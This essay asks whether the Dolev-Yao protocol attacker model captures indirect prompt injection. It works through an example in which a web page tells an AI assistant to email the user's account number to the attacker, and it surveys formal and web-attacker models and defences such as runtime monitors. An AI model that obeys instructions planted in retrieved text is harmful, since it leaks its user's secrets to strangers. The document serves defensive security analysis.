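# Does the Dolev-Yao attacker model capture indirect prompt injection through retrieved documents?

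## The Dolev-Yao model and indirect prompt injection

The Dolev-Yao model is a formal model of communication protocols in which the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. It is named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who used it in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983) to determine which protocols keep a message secret from someone who can intercept traffic, alter it and send their own messages. Researchers have since extended the model well beyond public-key systems, and it remains a usual starting point for checking protocols by computer. *Model Specification using Rules*, in the manual for the current checking tool Tamarin, still describes the untrusted network as controlled by "a Dolev-Yao adversary".

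Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that let a language model read text and choose actions such as sending an email. Someone other than the user writes an instruction into a web page, message or file. The agent later fetches that text while working for the user and follows the instruction as if the user had given it. This looks much like the attacks Dolev and Yao studied, in which a hostile party sends a message to someone who holds a secret and obtains the secret without breaking the encryption. How far the resemblance goes depends on what the 1983 model assumes about the attacker, the cryptography and the recipient.

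### Why protocols needed a formal model

A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that two or more parties use to achieve something, such as agreeing on a key or proving who they are. In the late 1970s, the obvious worry was that an eavesdropper might decrypt intercepted messages. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) instead assumed that nobody could discover the keys by exhaustive search or cryptanalysis, and considered what could still go wrong if an intruder placed a computer on every communication path. Such an intruder could copy or alter parts of messages, replay old ones and send false ones. They acknowledged that this view might seem extreme but called it "the only safe one" for designing authentication protocols.

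A lot could still go wrong even if the cipher worked perfectly. In one of their protocols, A asks a trusted server for a fresh key to talk to B. The server's reply, which only A can decrypt, contains the new key and B's name. The reply needs the name, even though A knows whom it asked about, because the request was sent unencrypted. Without the name, an intruder could change "B" to "X" in the request before it reached the server. The server would then issue a key for A and X, and A would talk to X while believing it was B.

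Needham and Schroeder ended by warning that protocols of this kind are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to expose, and they asked for techniques to verify them. Denning and Sacco then found such an error in Needham and Schroeder's own designs. An enemy who had obtained one session key, and had copied the message that introduced it, could pretend indefinitely to be the originator of the conversation. *Authentication Revisited* later described a remedy. That experts missed the flaw suggests that careful reading is a poor way to check a protocol. Dolev and Yao gave much the same reason for their paper. They argued that protocols can fail in complicated ways and that informal arguments for their security are easy to get wrong. A precise model would allow proof, with very few assumptions about how the attacker behaves.

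### The assumptions of 1983

The paper deals with public key encryption. Every user X has an encryption function $E_X$, which anyone can look up in a public directory, and a decryption function $D_X$, which X keeps private. Each undoes the other, so $E_XD_X = D_XE_X = 1$. Knowing $E_X(M)$ and the whole directory reveals nothing about the message $M$. A message on the network consists of the sender's name, the text and the receiver's name, and only the text is encrypted.

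Dolev and Yao then list what they assume:

1. The public key system is perfect. Nobody can break the one-way functions, nobody can tamper with the public directory, everyone has access to every $E_X$, and only X knows $D_X$.
2. Only the two users who wish to communicate take part in a two-party protocol. No third party helps with encryption or decryption.
3. Protocols are uniform, so every pair of users follows the same format and only the names change.
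4. The attacker, whom they call the saboteur, is an active eavesdropper with three powers. (a) He can obtain any message passing through the network. (b) He is a legitimate user of the network, and so can start a conversation with any other user. (c) He will have the opportunity to be a receiver to any user.

The first item is what later writers mean by perfect cryptography: nobody can decrypt or forge a protected message without the right key.

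The formal definition of security lets the saboteur, Z, block and replace messages and impersonate other users, although the list of his powers mentions only obtaining messages, not stopping them. The definition treats honest users as operators, which turn one string into another. Once Z has picked up a string, he can apply any encryption function to it, or his own decryption function $D_Z$. He can also open a conversation with B under A's name, send B any string and collect what B computes from it. And he can wait until A starts a conversation with B, intercept one of B's replies before it reaches A, replace it with a string of his choice and collect what A computes from that.

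A protocol is insecure if some finite sequence of these operations, applied to some message that X and Y exchange, reduces it to the plaintext. In symbols, if $N_i(X,Y)M$ is the $i$-th message, the protocol is insecure when $\gamma N_i(X,Y)$ reduces to the identity for some $i$ and some finite string of operators $\gamma$. This definition ignores probability and the effort an attack takes. Dolev and Yao note that the last kind of operation depends on A starting a conversation, which may never happen, but they include it to cover the worst case.

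### A protocol that gives its secret away

Their first example has two steps. A wants to send B a secret $M$, and B is to confirm receipt by sending it back:

- A sends B the message $(A, E_B(M), B)$.
- B answers with $(B, E_A(M), A)$.

Both messages carry $M$ encrypted so that only the intended receiver can read it. To break the protocol, the saboteur Z intercepts A's message. He cannot read $E_B(M)$, but he sends it unchanged to B with his own name in the sender field, as $(Z, E_B(M), B)$. B takes this for an ordinary opening message from Z and follows the protocol, decrypting the text, encrypting the contents for Z and returning $(B, E_Z(M), Z)$. Z then applies $D_Z$ to recover $M$.

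In operator form B's reply to Z is $E_ZD_B$, and the whole attack is one line:

$$D_Z \, E_Z D_B \, E_B(M) = M.$$

The repaired protocol encrypts the sender's name along with the message. A now sends $E_B(MA)$, where $MA$ is $M$ with A's name attached, and B answers with $E_A(MB)$. If Z resends the first message under his own name, B decrypts it, finds A's name where Z's should be, and stops. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure against anything the saboteur can do.

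Dolev and Yao also try a version with another layer of encryption, in which A sends $E_B(E_B(M)A)$ and B answers with $E_A(E_A(M)B)$. The extra layer makes the protocol insecure. The saboteur, Z, adds his own name to B's answer, encrypts the result with $E_A$, and sends it to A as the start of a new conversation. Following the protocol, A removes two layers of encryption and treats what is inside, $E_A(M)$ with B's name attached, as the plaintext. A then returns it encrypted for Z, who now has $E_A(M)$ and can repeat the trick to get $M$. This flaw would be hard to guess without a model, because the extra encryption seems to make the protocol stronger.

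The paper gives an exact test for the simplest class of protocols, where users only encrypt and decrypt. Such a protocol is secure if and only if messages between X and Y always carry a layer of $E_X$ or $E_Y$, and no participant applies his own decryption function in a reply without also applying his own encryption function. B's reply in the first example, $E_AD_B$, fails the second condition because it applies $D_B$ without $E_B$. For protocols that also attach and check names, Dolev and Yao give an algorithm that decides security in time polynomial in the protocol's length.

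### The honest participant

In the first example, B is an honest participant, a party that does exactly what the protocol specifies, whatever message it receives. B has no malware, has leaked no key and has taken no bribe. The *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* describes honest agents as those who "faithfully execute the protocol without trying to cheat". In the tutorial's account, an honest participant waits for a message of the expected shape. It checks the parts it can, such as a name or a random number it sent earlier, and accepts any value in the parts it can't check. Then it sends the next message the protocol prescribes. The saboteur exploits such participants because they are predictable.

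Internet engineers have made the same assumption, that the machines at each end are secure and the network between them is hostile. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a draft from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, quotes older guidance under which designers assume that nobody has compromised the end-systems but that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel". Needham and Schroeder had also assumed that each party had a secure environment in which to compute.

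Dolev and Yao loosened this in one respect, by making the saboteur a legitimate user. The change matters because some attacks need a dishonest insider, including the one Gavin Lowe found on Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol after it had stood for 17 years. Cortier and Kremer explain the attack in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*. A opens a conversation with C, who is dishonest. C decrypts A's first message and re-encrypts it for B, posing as A. B replies with a secret random number, encrypted for A. C cannot read the reply, so C passes it along to A. A takes it for C's reply, decrypts the number and sends it back encrypted for C. C now knows a number that B believes only A and B know. Adding B's name to the reply prevents the attack.

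Cortier and Kremer acknowledge that one could argue about whether this counts as an attack, since the 1978 paper considered only parties who have secure machines and choose to communicate securely. They reply that this assumption may have been reasonable in 1978 but certainly isn't now, when computers run malware and people connect to malicious servers. The assumption about the participants became outdated even though the description of the network didn't change.

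### Attacker knowledge

Current versions of the model replace the strings of operators with a more general representation of attacker knowledge. This consists of the set $K$ of messages the attacker has seen, together with everything he can derive from them by fixed rules. There are only a few basic rules.

- Pairing: from $x$ and $y$, derive the pair $\langle x, y\rangle$.
- Splitting: from $\langle x, y\rangle$, derive $x$, and also $y$.
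- Encryption: from a message $m$ and a key $k$, derive $\{m\}_k$.
- Decryption: from $\{m\}_k$ and the key that opens it, derive $m$. For a shared key that is $k$ itself, and for a public key it is the matching private key.

Further rules of the same type cover other operations, such as signatures. The attacker can get only what the rules yield. In a small example from Cortier and Kremer, the attacker has seen $\langle k_1, k_2\rangle$, $\langle k_3, a\rangle$ and $\{n\}_{\langle k_1, k_3\rangle}$. He splits the first two to get $k_1$ and $k_3$, pairs those to form the key $\langle k_1, k_3\rangle$, and uses it to decrypt the third message and learn $n$. If he had never seen the second pair, he could not get $k_3$ and so could not learn $n$, however long he worked.

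The model represents the attacker's control of the network with two rules. Every message an honest participant sends is added to $K$, and every message an honest participant receives is one the attacker can derive from $K$. The second rule covers messages he lets through unchanged, since they are already in $K$. A secret $s$ is safe if the attacker can't derive it from $K$ at any point in any possible run of the protocol, with any number of conversations in any order. The *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* similarly defines security as having no reachable attack state.

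Dolev and Yao's first example translates easily into these terms. At the start, $K$ holds the names, the public keys and Z's private key. A's message adds $M$ encrypted for B, which Z cannot decrypt with any of the rules. Z sends B the same ciphertext with his own name beside it, which he can do because both parts are in $K$. B's reply adds $M$ encrypted for Z, and Z can then use the decryption rule to add $M$ to $K$. The derivation rules account only for this last step, because B did the re-encryption.

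The tutorial compares its attacker to someone who can call a library of encryption and decryption functions but doesn't know the mathematics behind them. Proofs in the model therefore don't cover an attacker who finds a flaw in the cipher. In return, the abstraction allows automation. For the rules above, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a given message is derivable from a given set. Whether a whole protocol is secure over unlimited conversations is undecidable in general. Tools exist that handle many real cases, but they may never finish on some.

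The way these models represent messages also matters for AI agents. As Cortier and Kremer explain, the models represent messages as terms, which keep a message's structure but discard its exact content. Keys and names are symbols. An English sentence would be another symbol, and no rule would depend on its meaning.

### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop in which an AI agent works into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives its prompts, which are standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may retrieve background material from a database. It may reason about what to do next. The language model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and body of an email. The surrounding software executes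 the call. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

Everything the model reads during a task accumulates in its context. Wang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary programs, which have separate interfaces for separate kinds of input. An agent's developer can put labels between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page, but the model processes them all as a single sequence, and text in one part can imitate text in another. This makes the agent vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in a retrieved document "as if the user had given them" (Dongol, 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*). A retrieved document is any web page, email, file or database passage that an agent fetches while carrying out a task.

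Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and published the first systematic study of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research on prompt injection had mostly considered users who typed hostile instructions themselves, to get round a system's restrictions or extract its hidden prompt. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks in which the user is the victim. They found that Bing Chat, running in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, would take instructions from the page the user had open, even when the user couldn't see the text. They also described attacks on assistants that can read and send a person's email and access personal data, and suggested that a message could spread from one such assistant to the next like a computer worm. They argued that adding retrieval to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing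 an untrusted document becomes something like running untrusted code.

Later work has mostly described the attack more precisely. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for the user, and an external source that the agent consults. The problem is that the source has no authority to direct the agent but ends up directing it anyway. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that an injected instruction can affect not only the model's answer but also which tool it picks, what arguments it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

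According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker using indirect prompt injection needs no access to the channel between user and agent, only a place to put content that the agent will read. The survey cites tests on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, with attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the injected instruction achieves the attacker's goal) between 50 and 80 percent. Nobody has yet found a fix inside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with older flaws in which software confused data with commands. Each of the older flaws has a structural fix, but they list the one for prompt injection as open.

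### Alice's assistant and Mallory's page

Suppose Alice has an AI assistant that holds her account number, $s$, and can send email. She asks it to summarise a web page. Mallory, cryptographers' traditional name for a malicious party, has written an instruction on that page for any assistant that reads it to email him the user's account number. The assistant's connections to Alice, the web server and the mail service are all encrypted, as is the mail service's connection to Mallory.

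The assistant fetches the page, and Mallory's line enters the context alongside Alice's request. The model writes a tool call to email Mallory with $s$ in the body, and the mail tool sends the email. The assistant then writes the summary. Alice reads it and may never notice the email. Dongol uses a similar case, in which the hostile text arrives by email and contains an instruction for the agent to fetch a URL on the attacker's website that includes the account number.

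Mallory has used few of the saboteur's powers. He has not intercepted or blocked any messages or impersonated anyone. On the network, he needs only the abilities of a web attacker, someone who runs a website but can neither read nor forge other people's traffic. He starts with his own text, his own keys and everyone else's public keys, and no derivation rule lets him get $s$ from these. He ends up with $s$ because a party entitled to hold it sent it to him over a properly encrypted connection, which is also how Z got $M$ from B.

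The two cases differ in why the secret-holder sent the secret. B returned $M$ to Z because the protocol explicitly requires every receiver to return the message to the sender named in it. Alice's task, however, has no step in which the assistant writes to Mallory. If the assistant's protocol is to fetch the page, summarise it and show Alice the result, then an honest participant never sends the email, and $s$ counts as safe in the model. The email appears in the model only if the assistant's protocol includes a rule to follow instructions in the text it reads.

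## The case that a hostile document is a Dolev-Yao message

Needing an extra rule for the assistant doesn't necessarily count against the Dolev-Yao model. The model doesn't specify what each honest participant does with the messages it receives, so the analyst has to do that for every protocol. On this view, once the analyst specifies that an assistant follows instructions in web pages, Mallory's page is one more message from a hostile user, and the analyst will find the attack with the usual methods.

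### The saboteur as an ordinary user

Mallory controls only a website, but he can still act much like the saboteur in Dolev and Yao's 1983 paper. That saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can open a conversation with anyone and send any string he can construct. In the paper's first example, he steals $M$ by sending B a copied ciphertext under his own name. Publishing a page for an assistant to fetch is similar but easier, since Mallory doesn't need to copy anything.

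The early papers also assumed that the attacker would use honest people as tools. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982), in *On the Security of Ping-Pong Protocols*, studied protocols in which two parties take turns transforming the last message and sending it back. Their saboteur starts runs of the protocol with other users "in order to use their responses". As in Dolev and Yao's model, his operators include the honest users' replies.

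Dolev and colleagues give the saboteur a little more power than the 1983 definition does, in a way that fits prompt injection. He can obtain even the opening message of a run on a text $W$ of his choice, because he "may be able to convince X to initiate" the protocol with it. The model does not cover how he convinces X. This is about as close as the early work comes to an attacker who persuades an honest party to act. But X still only applies the first string of operators to $W$ and sends the result, as the protocol prescribes for an opening message.

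Another argument is that the Dolev-Yao model covers the worst case. An attacker who loses a power can't derive any new messages, so a proof that the saboteur, who controls the whole network, can't get Alice's account number also holds against Mallory, who only runs a website. An attack that works for the saboteur may not work for Mallory, since it may use powers that Mallory lacks. Dolev and colleagues accept that some readers will find their assumption too conservative, but they point out that their algorithm for checking security still works if the saboteur is restricted, as long as the restrictions are the same for every user.

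### The most powerful symbolic attacker

This argument depends on the Dolev-Yao attacker being the worst case, which was long an unproved assumption. The designers of protocol-checking tools assumed that every attack combined moves from a fixed set, such as splitting, decrypting and re-encrypting messages. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Iliano Cervesato described protocols and attackers in a single language of rewriting rules, each of which replaces some facts about the current state with others. He also added a check on which data each party may use, so that no rule could let someone use a key they had no right to. He proved that the Dolev-Yao attacker can emulate any attacker that can be expressed within those limits.

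*Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) cites Cervesato for the claim that the Dolev-Yao model "can simulate any other possible attackers". This claim is too broad, because the proof covers only symbolic attackers.

In *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli*, Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato (2000) asked how much weaker an attacker could be without losing any attacks. In the standard model, a compromised participant shares everything with the attacker. Their "Machiavellian" participants are dishonest but self-interested. They will join in an attack, but they won't hand over their long-term keys, and they send only messages that look like legitimate messages of the protocol. To make "look like" precise, the paper defines the skeleton of a message, $sk(m)$, which keeps the pattern of pairing and encryption but replaces each item with its kind, such as "random number" or "short-term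 key". A Machiavellian attacker may send $m$ only if $sk(m)$ matches the skeleton of one of the protocol's own messages.

A single Machiavellian attacker can mount every attack available to any number of Dolev-Yao attackers. This is because several attackers who share what they know are no stronger than one attacker who knows all of it. Honest participants also reject any message with the wrong skeleton, so only the attacker could use such a message, and he doesn't need to send it. The result assumes that the protocol never transmits long-term keys, even encrypted, and that honest participants know the whole skeleton of every message they receive. Syverson and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic for the contents of a message the recipient can't decrypt, but they expected more careful definitions to remove the problem.

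Both results seem to support the case. Well-formed messages are enough for any attack in the model, and Mallory's page is a well-formed web page. One attacker can also stand in for the owners of several hostile pages, so the analyst does not need to ask whether they are cooperating.

But the standard model is symbolic. It reduces messages to abstract terms and rules out statistical attacks, as Syverson and Cervesato explain in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (2001). Halpern and Pucella add in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (2006) that it can't handle probability or an attacker who knows information specific to the protocol. Someone who tries forty phrasings of an instruction to find the one that a language model tends to obey relies on statistics and exact wording. The symbolic model would give a page containing that instruction and a page of recipes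 the same abstract structure, since both are text.

Both results are also limited to comparing attackers who face the same honest participants. They show that no symbolic attacker gets more out of those participants than the Dolev-Yao attacker does, but they don't cover a participant that starts doing things outside its protocol.

### The example with and without obedience

The case of Alice and Mallory is small enough to work through in full. Suppose that the assistant already holds the account number $s$, filed in its memory under the label $\mathsf{acct}$. It shares one encryption key, $k_A$, with Alice and another, $k_W$, with Mallory's web server. Email to Mallory travels under a key $k_M$ that he knows. Write $u$ for the address of the page, $p$ for its text and $sum(p)$ for the summary. If the assistant only summarises, there are four messages:

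1. Alice sends the assistant $\{\langle \mathsf{summarise}, u\rangle\}_{k_A}$.
2. The assistant sends the web server $\{u\}_{k_W}$.
3. The web server answers with $\{p\}_{k_W}$.
4. The assistant sends Alice $\{sum(p)\}_{k_A}$.

*Solving the insecurity problem for assertions* (2023) states the secrecy question in its usual form, as whether any execution ends with the intruder able to derive the secret. If we favor the attacker by giving Mallory every power of the saboteur, his knowledge $K$ contains all four messages, the public names, the page he wrote, and the keys $k_W$ and $k_M$.

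The account number occurs in none of these, not even inside a ciphertext. Pairing and encryption only build on what is already in $K$, while splitting and decryption only extract parts of it, so none of the rules can introduce $s$. The assistant's own steps can't introduce it either, because the summary is built from $p$, and whatever text Mallory substitutes for $p$ also comes from $K$. By induction, $s$ never becomes derivable, however many conversations take place. Mallory couldn't get it even if he learned $k_A$, which would only let him read Alice's request and her summary. (This does assume that the summary depends on the page alone. A real language model with $s$ in its context might mention it.)

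Now add an obedience rule, under which the assistant carries out instructions found in text it reads. Informally, on reading "send $x$ to M", the assistant emits $x$ to M. The instruction has to refer to $x$ by a label, because Mallory can't write the account number itself into his page without already knowing it. So the precise rule is that, on reading $\langle \mathsf{send}, n, M\rangle$, the assistant looks up the item filed under $n$ and sends it to M encrypted with $k_M$. Mallory can write this instruction with $\mathsf{acct}$ in place of $n$, since the words are public. The secret is then derivable in two steps:

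$$p = \langle \mathsf{send}, \mathsf{acct}, M\rangle \;\Longrightarrow\; \{s\}_{k_M} \in K \;\Longrightarrow\; s \in K.$$

The obedience rule gives the first arrow and ordinary decryption gives the second.

Neither step involves intercepting, blocking or forging anything. Mallory needs only his website, his mailbox and the assistant's added obedience rule to get $s$. Without that rule, he doesn't get $s$ even if he controls the network.

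Dongol isolates the same ingredient in a more detailed model of an agent, in which a parser examines a piece of retrieved content and either finds a tool call or finds nothing. If it finds a call, the agent makes that call and then returns to its plan where it left off, much as Alice's assistant sends the email and then finishes the summary. Dongol proves that if the parser never finds a call, the agent behaves exactly like a reference agent that only follows its plan.

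Adding such rules is normal practice. Tamarin generates the standard attacker's rules automatically, but users can add others for capabilities specific to a scenario, as *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) explains. A cruder option would be to declare the assistant corrupt. *Modelling Agent-Skipping Attacks in Message Forwarding Protocols* (2022) uses rules that put a participant fully under the attacker's control, and defines security as "either the attacker doesn't know the value, or one of the two parties is corrupt". But if reading Mallory's page makes an assistant corrupt, that statement is true of every assistant that reads it, whether or not the account number leaks. The obedience rule is more informative because it gives Mallory only what the assistant can look up and send.

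### Prompt injection as an extra power

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, extend the Dolev-Yao attacker to AI agents explicitly. They studied five protocols that agents use to reach tools or each other. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by Anthropic for connecting agents to tools and data. Their attacker has the usual control of the network and three additional powers:

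- Prompt injection: he places directives in a tool's output that the language model interprets as instructions.
- Capability inflation: he forges or exaggerates the description of what a tool or agent is allowed to do.
- Delegation amplification: he passes on more authority than he was given, when one agent hands a task to another.

They then state 11 principles that an agent protocol should satisfy. The relevant one, prompt integrity, requires that external inputs, such as tool outputs and messages from other agents, cannot modify system prompts or control directives. They write each protocol and principle in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change, and run a program that explores every reachable state of a small version of the system. When the program reaches a state that breaks a principle, it prints the steps that led there.

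Checking the five protocols against the 11 principles revealed 33 specification-level violations. They differ in seriousness, since some break a protocol's own mandatory rules and others concern things the specification never mentions. The prompt integrity violation in MCP breaks a mandatory rule. Zheng and Zhang quote the specification as requiring servers to sanitise tool outputs, and they found that the reference software does no sanitising.

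They also converted the printed sequences into tests, ran 42 of them against reference software for two of the protocols and against official servers, and report that these confirmed violations in running code. They then built five models in which protocols are joined through shared software, and these violated 20 of 21 further conditions. In one case, an instruction injected through MCP crosses a bridge into a protocol for delegating tasks, where an agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Zheng and Zhang stress that analysing the protocols one at a time would have missed all 20 violations. That is partly true by definition, because the conditions are about the connection between protocols.

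The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation found at that size is valid for the model, but finding none would not show that a larger system is safe. Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full attack sequences and detailed test results until the affected developers have had time to respond, so outsiders can't yet check how many of the violations matter in practice.

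This work shows that the usual Dolev-Yao framework can express prompt injection. States, rules, a hostile party and a search for bad outcomes all carry over, and the search finds attacks that combine injection with other weaknesses. The work is weaker evidence that the 1983 attacker could already inject prompts, because Zheng and Zhang had to add that power.

Cervesato's result implies that the Dolev-Yao attacker can already emulate anything a symbolic attacker can do. If injection were such a power, adding it would create no new attacks, but in Alice's case it creates one. Injection must therefore be something other than a symbolic attacker's power. The definition of prompt injection in *AgentRFC* suggests that the added power partly describes the recipient, because Mallory places the directive but the language model "interprets" it as an instruction.

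Zheng and Zhang anticipated a related complaint, that whoever builds the model writes the attack into it. They label every step as belonging to the protocol, the environment or the attacker, so that a reader can see which violations need an attacker. The labels make that assumption visible but do not show that it is true. If a model includes a step that turns tool output into a directive, any protocol that does nothing to block that step will violate prompt integrity.

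Their survey of the protocols supports the same conclusion. They divide what an agent protocol should specify into six layers, from transport security at the bottom to audit at the top. Only transport security is complete in all four protocols they compare, because all four inherit standard web encryption. An attacker on the network would operate at that layer, and the gaps are all in the layers above it.

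Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, also model MCP as a system of states and transitions, but they exclude attacks on the language model's own reasoning, including sophisticated prompt injections, from their formal model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, suggests adapting Tamarin and similar tools to check the integrity and authentication of MCP messages. It also notes that there is no rigorous guarantee that an agent won't mistake malicious input for instructions. If injection were plainly a Dolev-Yao attack, one would expect these tools to cover both problems.

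*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) provides the best practical evidence for treating injection as a protocol problem. It reports that MCP lets servers claim arbitrary permissions and send the client's language model requests whose origin isn't authenticated. Adding proof of permissions and message authentication reduced attack success rates from 52.8 to 12.4 percent and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message. So a good share of those attacks depended on the kind of flaw that Needham and Schroeder worried about, where a recipient can't tell who sent a message or what the sender is entitled to do. Alice's case is different because Mallory's page openly comes from Mallory's website.

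### A rule that every useful agent fails

The obedience rule, which assumes that an assistant obeys everything it reads, exaggerates how real models behave, since they ignore many injected instructions. The rule also seems to fail too many agents to help anyone choose a defence. Any agent fails if it reads text by strangers, holds private information and can send messages to the outside, and most of the agents people want do all three.

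The Dolev-Yao model was meant to determine whether a leak is possible, not how likely it is. Dolev and Yao count an attack even if it depends on a conversation that a user may never start. This makes some sense when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a language model that ignores an instruction once may ignore it every time, but the attacker can reword it.

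Some designs keep $s$ underivable even with the obedience rule in force. Suppose a runtime monitor, meaning trusted software outside the language model that allows or refuses each tool call, permits email only to Alice. Even if the assistant follows all of Mallory's instructions, the most it can emit is $\{s\}_{k_A}$, which Mallory can't decrypt. Or suppose the assistant has no access to the account number while it is reading pages by strangers. Then nothing is stored under $\mathsf{acct}$, and the instruction has no effect.

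The rule's severity is useful for defences like these because a design that protects $s$ when the assistant always obeys will also protect it when the assistant obeys only sometimes. But the rule has to cover every way the assistant can send data out, including fetching a web address that contains the account number. If an analyst considers only email, they could approve a design that leaks data through web requests.

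The obedience rule can separate designs that block the consequences of obedience from designs that don't, but it can't rank defences that make obedience rarer. A model trained to resist injection gets the same verdict as one without that training if it can still be fooled once. By this standard, Maloyan and Namiot's system is insecure at both 52.8 percent and 12.4 percent, although the difference would matter to anyone running it.

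Absolute secrecy is also the wrong requirement for some ordinary tasks. If Alice asks her assistant to email the account number to her landlord, the landlord can derive $s$ without any injection, and this counts as a leak if the landlord is a possible attacker. To avoid this result, the definition must compare what the agent does with and without the hostile text.

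## The case for a weaker attacker who only publishes content

Web security researchers have long studied attackers who run a website but don't control the network. On their view, the Dolev-Yao attacker is the wrong starting point for indirect prompt injection, because he controls the network and the attack doesn't require that. They think a model of the web would better describe an attacker who only publishes content.

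### Three attackers on the web

Akhawe, Barth and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, modelled browsers, servers, scripts and the requests that pass between them. They wrote the core of the model in Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples up to a fixed size. They usually asked how powerful an attacker must be to defeat a security mechanism, instead of asking whether the mechanism is secure. They defined three attackers:

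- The web attacker runs at least one web server and can answer requests to it with anything he likes. He owns domain names and holds valid certificates for them, so his pages arrive over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. When someone visits his site, his page can use the browser's ordinary functions, such as submitting a form to another site.
- The active network attacker can do all of this, and can also read, alter and block any unencrypted traffic. He can't read or change HTTPS traffic between honest parties.
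- The gadget attacker is a web attacker who can also place limited content on honest sites, such as a link in a blog comment, an image in a forum or a small embedded program.

The active network attacker is close to Dolev and Yao's saboteur, with the browser's functions added. Akhawe and colleagues call the web attacker's abilities "decidedly weaker" than those of the usual network attacker, because he can neither eavesdrop on other people's messages nor forge them. They also consider him the most important of the three attackers for the mechanisms they know.

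Attacks through documents fit this scheme easily. Mallory is a web attacker when he puts his instruction on his own site, and a gadget attacker when he puts it in a hotel review or a comment on a site that Alice trusts. He needs to be a network attacker only if he wants to change someone else's page on its way to the assistant, and that works only if the page travels unencrypted.

A gadget attacker can add text to an honest site's encrypted page through the comment form, while someone who controls the network can't alter that page. The gadget attacker is therefore not simply a weaker version of the network attacker. Dolev and Yao's saboteur could also add the text, since he is a legitimate user, but only if the analyst has modelled the site as a participant that republishes what its users send. So a security proof against the saboteur covers Mallory's review only if the model includes the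 review form.

### Attackers in recent work on agents

Recent papers on agents define this attacker much as it was defined in 2010. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit definition. The attacker can host a website, monitor requests to it and insert a link into a page that the agent reads, but "CANNOT observe traffic to other websites", modify the agent, or watch the network from a privileged position such as an internet provider's. Using only these powers, Liang and colleagues offered the agent links on different topics and saw which it followed. They recovered the concepts in users' queries with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no omissions and no false guesses.

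In *Mind the Web* (2025), the attacker can post comments and reviews, place advertisements and tamper with shared documents, but "cannot execute arbitrary code or hijack browser sessions". *WAInjectBench* (2025) separates a site's owner, who controls everything on it, from a malicious user who can only post there. This is nearly the distinction between the web attacker and the gadget attacker. Other papers limit the attacker's access to the agent and leave out the network. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control a source that the agent reads, but not the model or the software around it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules out changes to the agent, its standing instructions and its tools.

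None of these attackers controls the network. The definitions reflect what researchers find realistic or interesting, and they don't rule out network attacks on agents. But so many definitions would be unlikely to omit network control if indirect prompt injection depended on it.

In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) assumes that the attacker controls some of the content on an honest site's page and can persuade the language model to follow any instruction it reads. This is a gadget attacker plus the obedience rule, which is an assumption about the recipient.

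### A sound protocol with a browser at one end

One of the 2010 case studies shows what can go wrong when a network protocol moves to the web. WebAuth was a login scheme used at Stanford and other universities. It followed Kerberos, a well-understood login protocol that descends from Needham and Schroeder's work. An ordinary login, slightly simplified, went like this:

1. Alice's browser asks an application server, such as a course website, for a page.
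2. The application server redirects the browser to a central login server.
3. Alice enters her password. The login server returns a link to the application server, containing an encrypted token that identifies her.
4. The browser opens the link. The application server checks the token and sets a cookie that keeps Alice logged in.

Suppose Mallory also has an account. He completes the first three steps himself, then stops and emails his link to Alice. If she clicks it, her browser carries out the fourth step, and the application server logs her in as Mallory. The token is genuine and every connection is encrypted. Akhawe and colleagues confirmed the attack on Stanford's system, and it also worked on a similar one at Berkeley. They suggest that a university might care because a student could use such a link to give outsiders a restricted download without revealing a password.

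The application server never checked that the browser finishing the login was the one that had started it. In a traditional network protocol the attack might have failed, because the client would reject the end of a login it hadn't begun. A browser stores much less about what it was doing, and a link is enough to make it send the crucial message. The cryptography still worked, but Alice's browser did not behave as the original design required.

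A language model differs more from a conventional protocol endpoint than a browser does. Mallory's link could only make Alice's browser deliver a token he already had, but his instruction to her assistant can make it look up something he doesn't have and send it to him. An agent also doesn't expect a particular message at each step, because it decides what to do next partly from what it has just read. A security proof for a protocol with a conventional client therefore gives little assurance about the same protocol with an agent in the client's place, unless someone has checked that the agent meets the proof's assumptions about the client.

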